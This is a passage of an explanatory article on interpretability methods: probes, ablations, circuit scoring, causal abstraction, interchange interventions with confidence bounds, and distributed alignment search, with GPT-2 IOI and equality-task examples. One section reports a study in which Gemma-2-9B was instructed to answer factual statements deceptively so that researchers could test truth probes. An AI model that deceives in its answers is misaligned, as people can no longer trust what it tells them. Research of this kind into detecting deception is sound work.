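# Causal Abstraction and Mediation Analysis as Tests of Representations That Predict Model Behavior

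## What can a probe or a single ablation tell us about a model's behavior?

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, often find an internal quantity that accompanies some behavior, such as a number that tends to be high just before a language model refuses a request. Causal abstraction and causal mediation analysis are two frameworks for testing whether that quantity helps produce the behavior or only accompanies it. Two simpler tools, the probe and the single ablation, answer part of that question.

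The practical aim is to use a quantity measured inside a model to predict what the model will do on an input nobody has tried. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use refusals to show why such predictions depend on identifying the right cause. A model may refuse because it has represented the request as toxic, or because the request contains something that often occurs in toxic text, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Both mechanisms could produce the same refusals on the inputs a researcher has collected. On inputs where the two mechanisms lead to different behavior, a prediction based on the wrong one fails. This is a problem of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs on which someone fitted or tested a measure and those on which they use it.

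### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. For a given input, the vector at one layer and token position is an activation, and each entry in it is a neuron. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers have used for many of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

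*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that runs the whole length of the model. The token vectors enter it first. Every head and MLP then reads from the stream and adds its output back. Because these outputs are summed, any component's output can reach every later component, including ones many layers away. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

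An activation in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a linear subspace is the set of points one can reach by adding multiples of a few directions. Researchers look for concepts in directions and subspaces because interpretable features often don't line up with single neurons, as Mueller and colleagues point out. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarizes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces.

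### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to continue an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary". A simple rule solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

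That percentage compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) counted correct answers and found that GPT-2 small got 79.7% of the paper's prompts right. The paper chose the task partly because the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, which leaves an outcome to predict from the activations.

Wang and colleagues reasoned from their account of the mechanism that GPT-2 small tells the names apart by detecting which one is repeated, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to make both names occur twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. In this small case, knowing the mechanism let them predict a failure under distribution shift, though they concede that anyone could have found these examples by trying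 hard enough.

### What a probe shows

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. A researcher labels a set of inputs (as past or present tense, say), runs the network on them, records the activations at some layer, and trains the classifier to recover the labels without changing the network. High accuracy on held-out inputs shows that the activations carry the information in a form the classifier can extract, but not that the network uses it, because the procedure never examines the network's output. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where good enough equipment could recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does nothing with it.

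Networks can carry information that their task gives them no reason to use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the judgment. Probes on the resulting networks still told past from present with about 78 to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Probes on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored about the same. Much of the tense information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%. In separate synthetic tasks, probes beat chance even on a property that Ravichander and colleagues had scattered through the data as random noise.

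A probe with enough capacity may also succeed by memorizing which words go with which label. Control tasks test for this by giving words random labels and measuring how well the probe learns them. This shows whether the probe's success depends on the concept, but testing whether the network depends on it requires changing the activations and looking at the output. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 by removing the direction a probe had found and measuring how much performance dropped. They found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how important the information is for the task.

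A more recent paper, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), found that the features most aligned with a probe were mostly not the ones with the most effect on the model's answers. The probe was for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, which was instructed to answer factual statements deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways: by alignment with the probe, and by how strongly a small change in the feature shifts the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top hundred of both lists. Removing features on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%,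 and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features mostly affected the probe's own output. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the difference remained but shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%.

A low probe score also doesn't prove that a part of the model has no effect on its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, object tokens in the middle layers influenced the answer even though the count was hard to decode from them. In the final layer, a probe could easily decode the count from the object tokens, but those tokens had no influence on the answer.

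A probe can still help forecast a model's behavior as long as the quantity it decodes stays correlated with that behavior. But probe accuracy on one set of inputs gives little reason to expect the correlation to hold on another, because it doesn't show whether the model's output depends on that quantity.

### What an ablation shows

Ablation does change the network. It removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to some fixed or borrowed value while the rest of the computation runs as usual. In the notation of causal inference the altered output is

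F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)),

where M is the model, x the input, a the activation under study and ã its replacement. The word "do" marks that the researcher forces the value, whatever the input would have produced.

The result then depends on the choice of ã. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset, and they found the results noisy. Mean ablation uses the average over a reference set, which removes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant. For IOI, they averaged over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, so an ablated head's output still indicates that a name belongs here, but not which one. Resample ablation uses the activation from one other input, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers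 for". Another method adds random noise to the token vectors at the start of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) prefer mean and resample ablation because zeros and noise can push the network far from any state it normally enters.

If an ablation changes the output, then the output depended on the ablated part, on this input and with this replacement. A probe can't establish that, but we still learn little from it about what the part represents. Li and Subramani identified the heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks, from addition to multiple-choice science questions, in several language models. With one standard method for selecting the components, removing a task's own set hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the set for a different task. The sets overlapped heavily, and in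 Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLPs. Removing a component that every task needs will hurt whichever task the researcher tests, and this will look like evidence that the component is specific to that task. Single neurons were more task-specific, with a gap of 29.4 percentage points, but the neurons that recurred across examples of a task typically made up only about 4% of those that mattered for any one example.

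The damage may also come from the altered activation rather than the lost information. Later layers receive a vector unlike any they received in training, which alone can cause errors. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered with a valid "True" or "False" and that the ablation removed only a small share of the activation, 5.7% of its length on average. These checks can detect severe disruption but cannot rule out a subtler effect of the same kind.

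### When another part takes over: A OR B

A part of a model can matter even if ablating it changes nothing. For example, suppose a network has two internal parts, A and B, each of which is either 1 or 0, and outputs 1 whenever A OR B is 1. On the input under study, both parts are 1. Ablation sets a part to 0. The table compares this network with one that computes A AND B and with one that ignores both parts and always outputs 1.

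| Parts removed | A OR B | A AND B | Ignores both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Removing one part at a time can't distinguish the OR network from the network that ignores A and B, because each single removal has an effect of 0. Removing both parts has an effect of 1, which can't be attributed to either part alone. In the AND network, the single effects add up to too much instead. Each removal destroys the output, so the effects sum to 2 even though the output can fall by only 1.

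A researcher who removed A, saw no change and wrote it off would predict that the output does not depend on A for other inputs either. That prediction fails on an input where B is 0, because the output then follows A completely. The ablation result was correct for the input tested, but it did not generalize.

GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads for the IOI task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three heads that normally copy the name lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Testing combinations of heads would expose every backup, but the 144 heads of this small model already form 10,296 pairs, and the number of larger groups grows exponentially.

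### How far the scores depend on the method

Ablation also serves to test whole explanations. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to some hypothesis, produces a behavior. To score it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behavior is left. For IOI the usual score is the share of the logit difference that survives:

score = 100 × (F<sub>right</sub> − F<sub>wrong</sub>) / (M<sub>right</sub> − M<sub>wrong</sub>),

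where F gives the logits of the ablated model and M those of the intact one. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for IOI and found that it kept 87%. A score can exceed 100%, because some components outside a circuit may work against the right answer, and it drops below 0% if the wrong name comes out ahead.

Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small, reasonable changes to the procedure. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, in one version to a median well above 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from other prompts instead of with averages, and when they ablated every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification. Some combinations of changes gave scores below 0%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave higher values than dividing one average by another.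 If Wang and colleagues had used another procedure, they might have trusted the circuit less or drawn it differently.

Even with the procedure held fixed, the circuit's score depended on the prompt. The circuit scored better with the two names in one order than in the other, and the scores for single prompts had an interquartile range of up to 50%, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. (The score is a ratio, which can become very large when the intact model's own logit difference is close to zero.) An average of 87% is thus compatible with poor agreement on many of the individual sentences that a forecast would need to cover.

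Miller and colleagues argue that no single type of ablation is the correct one. They use tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a known program, so the algorithm is already known. One of these models outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections supplies only positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection appears unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it, so the connection appears essential. Both results are right, but for different questions, because the choice of ablation determines whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

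Later work has confirmed the instability and traced some of its sources. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on one input at a time, and found that the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often close to half its mean. With the fast approximations that researchers use in larger models, the standard deviation exceeded the mean. When Méloux and colleagues randomly resampled the dataset and searched for a circuit again, the connections shared by two resulting circuits averaged 56% of the connections found in either. Some of this variation is avoidable, since *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes an estimator that finds more stable circuits at comparable faithfulness. It also finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits,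 which is a source of variation that a better estimator will not remove.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is the widest survey of how a researcher's choices affect the circuit found. It searched GPT-2 small for circuits for the IOI task under 15,840 combinations of settings, all from published implementations. Of these, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Mahale then summarized each circuit in a plain statement of where in the model the behavior sits and how widely it spreads. These statements disagreed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement placed the behavior in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. The circuits were still more consistent with each other than random circuits of the same size, so the method does detect something. The study covers only one model and one task.

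However, different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, varying only how common the input tokens were. The circuits looked different, but they worked about equally well on one another's inputs, and a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model. Mahale tested for this kind of equivalence and did not find it. Whether one circuit reproduced the behavior was almost unrelated to whether another did. Both results can be true because Makou and colleagues kept the ablation method fixed and Mahale did not. Mahale's result is more troubling for forecasting, because two competent analysts could study the same model and predict different behavior.

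A stricter test needs a predicted output for each intervention. Predicting only that the score will drop is weak, because disrupting a general-purpose component or breaking the activations could lower it just as easily as changing the right representation. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a certain subspace stores which name occurred twice. Setting that subspace to its value from a sentence where Mary is the repeated name should then make the model answer "John", an answer that damage alone isn't especially likely to produce. The test must also separate the paths by which an input acts. Changing a name in the prompt alters the representation under study and, through the residual stream, many others, just as a new input to the toy network can switch A and B together. A change in the output is therefore evidence about A only if the researcher has specified the state of B during the test.

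## What does an interchange intervention test?

An interchange intervention runs a network on one input while setting one of its representations to the value it takes on another input. The researcher states a hypothesis about the network's algorithm as a high-level model, which is a small causal model with named variables, and uses it to predict the output before looking at the result. If the network and the high-level model respond the same way to matching interventions, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

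### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable's value from other variables. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value and leaving every other rule unchanged. Variables that depend on it are then computed using the new value.

A neural network is a causal model in which the neurons are variables and the weights and activation functions define the rules relating them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure and set these variables exactly, which they cannot do with a brain or an economy. But a complete list of the network's low-level rules is too long and detailed for a person to see which algorithm they carry out.

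The hierarchical equality task is small enough to work through by hand. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, so the answer is (a = b) = (c = d). The obvious high-level model has two intermediate variables:

- Left = (a = b)
- Right = (c = d)
- Output = (Left = Right)

A network could get every answer right without computing Left or Right, for instance by memorizing the answer to every combination of objects. An interchange intervention tests the hypothesis that the network computes both and stores each at a particular place.

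### When one model abstracts another

The formal definition must specify which states of the network correspond to which states of the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate the problem using an election with 99 voters and a campaign that can try to sway them with two advertisements. A simpler model replaces the individual votes with the totals for three groups of 33. Running an advertisement has an obvious counterpart in the simpler model, but forcing one voter's ballot does not, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 votes.

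For a neural network, the researcher assigns a separate group of neurons to each high-level variable and ignores the neurons left over. A function for each group translates its activations into a value of the variable. Together these functions form a map τ from states of the network to states of the high-level model. A second map, ω, translates interventions. The high-level model H is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention i that has a high-level counterpart,

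τ(N<sub>i</sub>(x)) = H<sub>ω(i)</sub>(τ(x)).

The researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the input and the intervention first and then run the high-level model. Both routes must end in the same state. Beckers and Halpern call this version, which divides the variables into separate groups, constructive abstraction.

Beckers and Halpern reached their definition by finding faults in looser ones. An earlier definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues, let the researcher choose freely which interventions to compare and how to pair them. Suppose that X₁ determines X₂ in one model, while the two are independent in another. If every permitted intervention on the independent model sets both variables to the same value, and the researcher pairs it with an intervention on X₁ alone, then each model qualifies as a transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern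 therefore require the map between the models' states, τ, to determine the map between their interventions, ω. In a simpler counterexample, with one possible input and no interventions, two unrelated models qualify. Agreement between two models is more informative when they have been compared over a wider range of inputs and interventions.

The definition allows the high-level model to leave out a great deal. Geiger and colleagues prove that every such alignment amounts to dropping some neurons, merging the rest into groups, and merging many activation values into one high-level value. For the equality task, they built a network by hand in which four neurons carry the differences between the first two objects. Left is True if all four neurons are zero and False for every other pattern they produce.

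Causal abstraction has several definitions, and Lorenz and Tull (2026) report in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is no consensus on when to use each. They propose a stricter definition, which also requires each rule in the high-level model to correspond to an identifiable part of the low-level model. Most experiments on neural networks adopt the less strict definition above and use interchange interventions to test whether a network meets it.

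### One swap, step by step

In this example, the base input, which the network will answer, is (1, 1, 2, 3), and the source input, which supplies the replacement value, is (4, 5, 6, 6). The hypothesis is that a certain location in the network stores Left.

1. Run the network on the source and store the activation at that location. Since 4 and 5 differ, the activation should stand for Left = False.
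2. Run the network on the base. With no intervention, Left is True, Right is False, and the output is False.
3. Run the base again, but put the stored activation in place of the one the network computes at that location. Let the later layers finish as usual.
4. Make the same change in the high-level model. Left is now False, from the source, and Right is still False, from the base. The two agree, so the output must be True.

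If the network also outputs True, it has passed this one test. The example is useful because the base and source inputs each give False on their own, so the network cannot pass by keeping the base's output or copying the source's.

Step 3 uses a value that the network computes on a real input. Stanford AI Lab describes interchange interventions as a special case of replacing a representation; other cases are setting it to zeros or adding noise. Using a real value also has a theoretical advantage. Geiger and colleagues define τ for the intermediate neurons only on activations that some input produces, because an arbitrary vector has no agreed meaning in the high-level model. Even so, the combination of the source's activation and the base's other activations may never occur in ordinary use.

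### Which wrong hypotheses does the swap expose?

Suppose the location stores something other than Left, and the rest of the network works correctly. The table shows the output after each of two swaps into the same base, one from the source above and one from a second source, (4, 4, 6, 6). The second source has Left = True, like the base, so the high-level model predicts that the output will stay False.

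| What the location really stores | Source (4, 5, 6, 6) | Source (4, 4, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Left, as hypothesized | True | False |
| Nothing the output depends on | False | False |
| The final answer | False | True |
| Both Left and Right | False | True |
| Right only | True | True |
| The object a only | True | True |
| The objects a and b | True | False |

The original swap reveals an error if the location is unused, stores the final answer, or stores both equalities. It misses two other errors, which the other source reveals. If the location stores Right, changing Right from False to True also makes the base's two equalities agree. If the location stores only the first object, the network compares the source's 4 with the base's 1, which differ, and so reaches the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

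If a location stores the objects a and b themselves, swapping its whole representation will not reveal this, whichever source the researcher chooses. Whatever the network later computes from the two objects will match the source's value of Left. The abstraction holds, but it would be misleading to say that the location stores whether a equals b. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, encountered this ambiguity in trained networks. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns where a variable is stored, and found perfect agreement with the high-level model on two tasks. In a language model that judged whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", they could split the supposed entailment variable into representations of the two words. In a network trained on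 hierarchical equality, they could not split the equality variables into representations of the objects.

A failed swap can also mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that the location is wrong, since the hypothesis specifies both. The same paper describes a tiny network that computes "p and q" with no errors. The network sums the values of its two hidden neurons and answers True if the total exceeds 1.8. On the base input (False, True), the neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94. On the source input (True, True), the first neuron's value is 0.60. If that neuron stored p, swapping its source value into the base run should make the answer True, but 0.60 + 0.94 is 1.54, so the network still answers False. This rules out the first neuron as the place where the network stores p. The network does represent p and q separately, but along directions rotated by 20 degrees from its two neurons, and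 swaps along those directions succeed.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The definition of causal abstraction covers every input and every matching intervention. A complete check is feasible for the handmade equality network with three possible objects, which has 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with a separate source for each equality. Geiger and colleagues checked them all by computer and found no failures. A complete check is infeasible for a language model, and some swaps will almost certainly fail.

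Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), a measure that *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced. It is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts:

IIA = P[N<sub>L←s</sub>(b) = H<sub>V←s</sub>(b)].

Here b is the base input, s is the source input, L is the location in the network, and V is the high-level variable that L supposedly stores. The arrow means "set to the value it takes on". The probability is over the pairs of b and s that the researcher draws. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

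How good a score is depends on how often a network would match the predictions by chance. If a network adds three digits, there are 28 possible answers, so chance matches are rare. The equality task has only two answers, and its chance level depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose each object is equally likely to be any of three kinds. Two objects then match a third of the time, so a base and a source have the same value of Left 5/9 of the time. On those pairs, the correct prediction is that the output won't change. If the network solves the task, a location it never uses would therefore score 56%.

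With 20 kinds of object instead of three, matches occur only 5% of the time. Most bases and sources then have Left = False, and the same unused location scores 90.5%, even though the network hasn't improved. Whether an IIA of 90% is impressive or worthless depends on the set of pairs, so a paper that reports an IIA should also report the score of a location known to be irrelevant.

One remedy is to count only the pairs for which the high-level model predicts a changed answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call these pairs impactful in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). An unused location scores 0% on them. But when there are only two possible answers, a swap that reversed every answer would score 100%, so a good test set also needs pairs on which the answer should stay the same.

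A high average can also conceal a consistent error. In the equality task with 20 kinds of object, a location that stores only the first object, a, again has an IIA of 90.5%. When the source's first two objects differ, the network's output matches the prediction 95% of the time, because the source's a usually differs from the base's b as well. When the source's first two objects are the same, the match rate falls to 5%. These are the cases that would show whether the network has represented equality, but they are too rare to affect the average much. On inputs full of matching pairs, predictions based on the hypothesis would be wrong almost every time.

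Reporting the score separately for each kind of input would reveal this failure if the researcher separated the right kinds. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed a different safeguard in 2019, measuring an approximate abstraction by its largest error instead of its average. A single bad swap then determines the result. This is informative for a small network, but for a large one it would reject almost every hypothesis, including many that hold on most inputs. Later work sorts the inputs by whether the abstraction holds on them.

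### Why this is stricter than an ablation

In an interchange intervention, the researcher must predict a specific output for each pair, whereas for an ablation of Left they could predict only a drop in accuracy. A network that answered at random would match the predictions on 20 pairs in a row less than once in a million tries.

The hypothesis also rules out certain effects. If a location stores Left, the source's c and d must not affect the answer, however strongly the activation there correlates with them. Ablating the location cannot test this because it removes everything the location carries at once.

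Swaps can also reveal the role of a part that has a backup. In the A OR B network, removing A changed nothing because B was still 1. If the test set includes a base on which A and B are both 0, swapping in A = 1 from a source must change the output from 0 to 1, which could not happen in a network that ignored A. But if B were 1 on every base, swaps would miss A's role, just as the ablation did.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues compared the test with probes. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of quantifiers and negations. BERT reached 88% on a difficult test split, against 46% for an older type of network. Their high-level model computes the relation between each pair of corresponding phrases in the two sentences, then combines these relations into an answer. Probes could decode one of its variables, the relation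 between the two object phrases, at nearly all the locations the researchers examined. This remained true after they subtracted the accuracy that the probes achieved on random labels.

The swaps identified only a few of those locations. The best was in the fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective. The abstraction held there on only part of the data, and the researchers restricted their interpretation to that part. The model had also answered all 1,000 of their test examples correctly, so the result concerns how it reaches right answers and gives little basis for predicting when it will go wrong.

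### Error bounds on the score

An IIA computed from a sample of swaps is an estimate. Researchers often watch the estimate as it comes in, stop when it looks settled, or go looking for failures, and ordinary confidence intervals are not valid under those habits. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals that are. The method begins by writing the score as an average over two distributions that the researcher must state:

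θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

D is the distribution of inputs and Π the distribution of interventions. Each test gets a score Y between 0 and 1. If Y is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't, θ is the true IIA.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then by Hoeffding's inequality the estimate lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, 738 tests are enough. But a researcher who checks the result after every batch has many chances to stop when the estimate happens to be far from θ. Asiaee therefore replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each test. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these intervals contain θ, so the guarantee holds whenever the researcher stops and for whatever reason.

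A simple way to build such a sequence is to widen the Hoeffding intervals until the error probabilities for all values of n sum to δ. The resulting intervals are valid but wide. A tighter construction uses an imaginary gambler who, for each candidate value of θ, bets that the scores will depart from it. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler ever multiplies the starting capital by 1/δ is at most δ. The interval therefore excludes any candidate against which the gambler reaches that multiple. When the scores vary little, wrong candidates are excluded quickly.

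Researchers can also use the method to search for failures. They draw some interventions from Π and others from a distribution that targets suspected weak points and may change as results come in. They then weight each score by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the mixture of the two distributions. The weighted average still estimates θ for the original Π, so searching for failures does not bias the estimate downward.

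Asiaee first applied this to a network that classifies handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. The high-level models were compressed versions of the network that kept between 64 and 256 of the 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. Each test swapped a random selection of the kept neurons between two images and compared the answers of the full and compressed networks. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version agreed with the full network on 99.0% of tests. When the chance was 50%, its agreement fell to 68.9%, and no compressed version came near the 90% threshold. Because the same compressed network produced both results, an IIA means little without the distribution of swaps.

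With the milder swaps, the betting method took 64 tests to certify that agreement was at least 90%, while the Hoeffding method took 1,141. The betting method's tighter intervals also make it easier to compare explanations. At the 50% setting, two ways of compressing the network differed by 3.3 percentage points. The Hoeffding margin of 6.7 points was too wide to tell them apart, but the betting margin of 1.6 points was narrow enough.

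The other experiment used GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Asiaee copied the activations of a circuit's heads from an intact prompt into a corrupted one and measured how much of the logit difference returned. The same bounds apply to this recovery score as to IIA. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2%. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 0.5 percentage points with the betting bound and 7 with the Hoeffding bound. Certifying a recovery of at least 95% took 357 tests for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head circuit. Asiaee limited each score to the range from 0 to 1, as the theory requires, so a prompt on which the patch overshot the intact model counts as a perfect recovery. Miller and colleagues found IOI scores far above 100%, so this limit could hide a real discrepancy.

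To check the guarantee, Asiaee repeated the digit experiment 500 times for each setting, including one that checked the interval every 10 tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. In that setting, the nominal 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time, and the 90% intervals 93.0%. The targeted search was also valid, but it did not reduce the number of tests needed. Showing that a poor abstraction scored below 70% took a median of 88 tests with random sampling and 118 with a targeted search that learned from earlier failures. Certifying a good abstraction took a median of 1,217 tests with random sampling and 3,800 with the targeted search.

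These bounds cover the error from testing a finite number of swaps. Asiaee states that they do not establish whether the abstraction captures the network's causal structure, and they hold only for the stated D and Π. The unused location in the equality task with 20 kinds of object has an IIA of 90.5%, so given enough tests, the method would correctly certify that its score is at least 90%.

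## How does distributed alignment search find a representation to test?

An interchange intervention tests a claim about where a network stores a variable, so the researcher has to choose a location first. Because a network may spread one variable over many neurons, distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction or subspace rather than individual neurons. It uses interchange interventions to guide the search.

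### Why swapping neurons can fail

Every attention head and MLP reads the residual stream through a weight matrix, so it can read a weighted combination of hundreds of neurons as easily as a single one. Training therefore does little to favor keeping each variable in separate neurons. If two variables share neurons, swapping the value of one neuron changes part of both variables.

The two-neuron network for "p and q" is a small example. With True as 1 and False as 0, its neurons have the values

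h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

Swapping h₁ transfers most of p but also some of q. Over all 16 pairs of a base and a source, the network's output matches the high-level model's 15 times, an IIA of 94%. A location the network never used would score 75%. The one failure is the earlier example, with (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source.

### The algorithm

Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in the same paper where they studied this small network. DAS learns a linear alignment map, which rotates the activation so that certain coordinates should stand for the high-level variable.

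1. Choose a high-level variable, a layer, a token position and a subspace size k.
2. Draw pairs of a base and a source. For each pair, run the high-level model on the base with the variable set to its source value, and record the output as the label.
3. Start with k random directions, each of length 1 and all at right angles, and stack them as the rows of a matrix Q.
4. Run the network on both inputs, and replace the base activation's component in the subspace with the source's.
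5. Let the later layers finish, compare the output with the label, and adjust Q by gradient descent so that the label becomes more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Compute the IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The replacement in step 4 is

r<sub>new</sub> = (I − QᵀQ) r<sub>base</sub> + QᵀQ r<sub>source</sub>.

Multiplying an activation by QᵀQ keeps only the part in the subspace, and multiplying by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. If the hypothesis has several variables, each gets its own subspace at right angles to the others.

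In the two-neuron network, the direction that stores p is Q = (0.94, 0.34), which is 20 degrees away from the first neuron. On the pair that failed before, the base activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source activation is (0.60, 1.28). The base's component along Q is −0.34 × 0.94 + 0.94 × 0.34 = 0, and the source's is 0.60 × 0.94 + 1.28 × 0.34 = 1. The swap therefore removes nothing from the base and adds (0.94, 0.34), giving

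r<sub>new</sub> = (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28).

The sum is 1.88, above the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs True, as predicted. Here r<sub>new</sub> equals the source's whole activation, because the two inputs differ only in p. The source (True, False) is a harder test, because its activation, (0.94, 0.34), sums to 1.28, and copying all of it would give False. This source's component along Q is also 1, so the swap again produces (0.60, 1.28) and the correct output, True.

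This direction passes on all 16 pairs. So does every direction between about 14 and 23 degrees from the first neuron, because the network's answer depends only on whether the sum exceeds 1.8. Even a perfect IIA may therefore determine the direction only roughly.

### What DAS adds to a probe, and how it can overfit

Like a probe, DAS learns directions from labeled examples, but its labels describe the network's output. If the small network had a third neuron that copied p but had no outgoing connections, a probe could read p from it perfectly. DAS training would not favor that neuron alone, because swapping its value never changes the output. However, a subspace that mixes an inert direction with an active one can pass the swap test and give a misleading result.

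A drawback of DAS is that it trains on the same quantity later used as the test. A k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional activation has k(d − k) adjustable parameters, or about 45,000 for 64 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Gradient descent uses them to find any direction that pushes the later layers toward the label, whether or not the network ordinarily relies on that direction. Testing on held-out pairs shows whether Q has memorized its training pairs, but not whether it exploits a regularity common to all the pairs, such as a small set of possible answers.

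### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to small feed-forward networks that solved the hierarchical equality task perfectly. When they tested the high-level model that computes both equalities, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, while the best alignment using whole neurons reached 73%. By the third layer, DAS scored about 50%, which is chance.

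One language test of distributed alignment search used a BERT model that judged pairs of sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Someone in a taxi is in a car, so the first sentence implies the second, but negating both sentences reverses the implication. The high-level model has one variable for the relation between the words and another for the negation. In the ninth layer, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 96% with a subspace size of 64 and 100% with 256, while the best alignment using whole neurons reached 51%.

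These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. They show that DAS could find a subspace that fits those pairs, but they don't measure how well it would do on new ones.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Trying every subspace size in its 4,096-dimensional activations would have been too slow, so they developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size. It rotates the whole activation and gives the i-th coordinate a weight

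m<sub>i</sub> = σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β),

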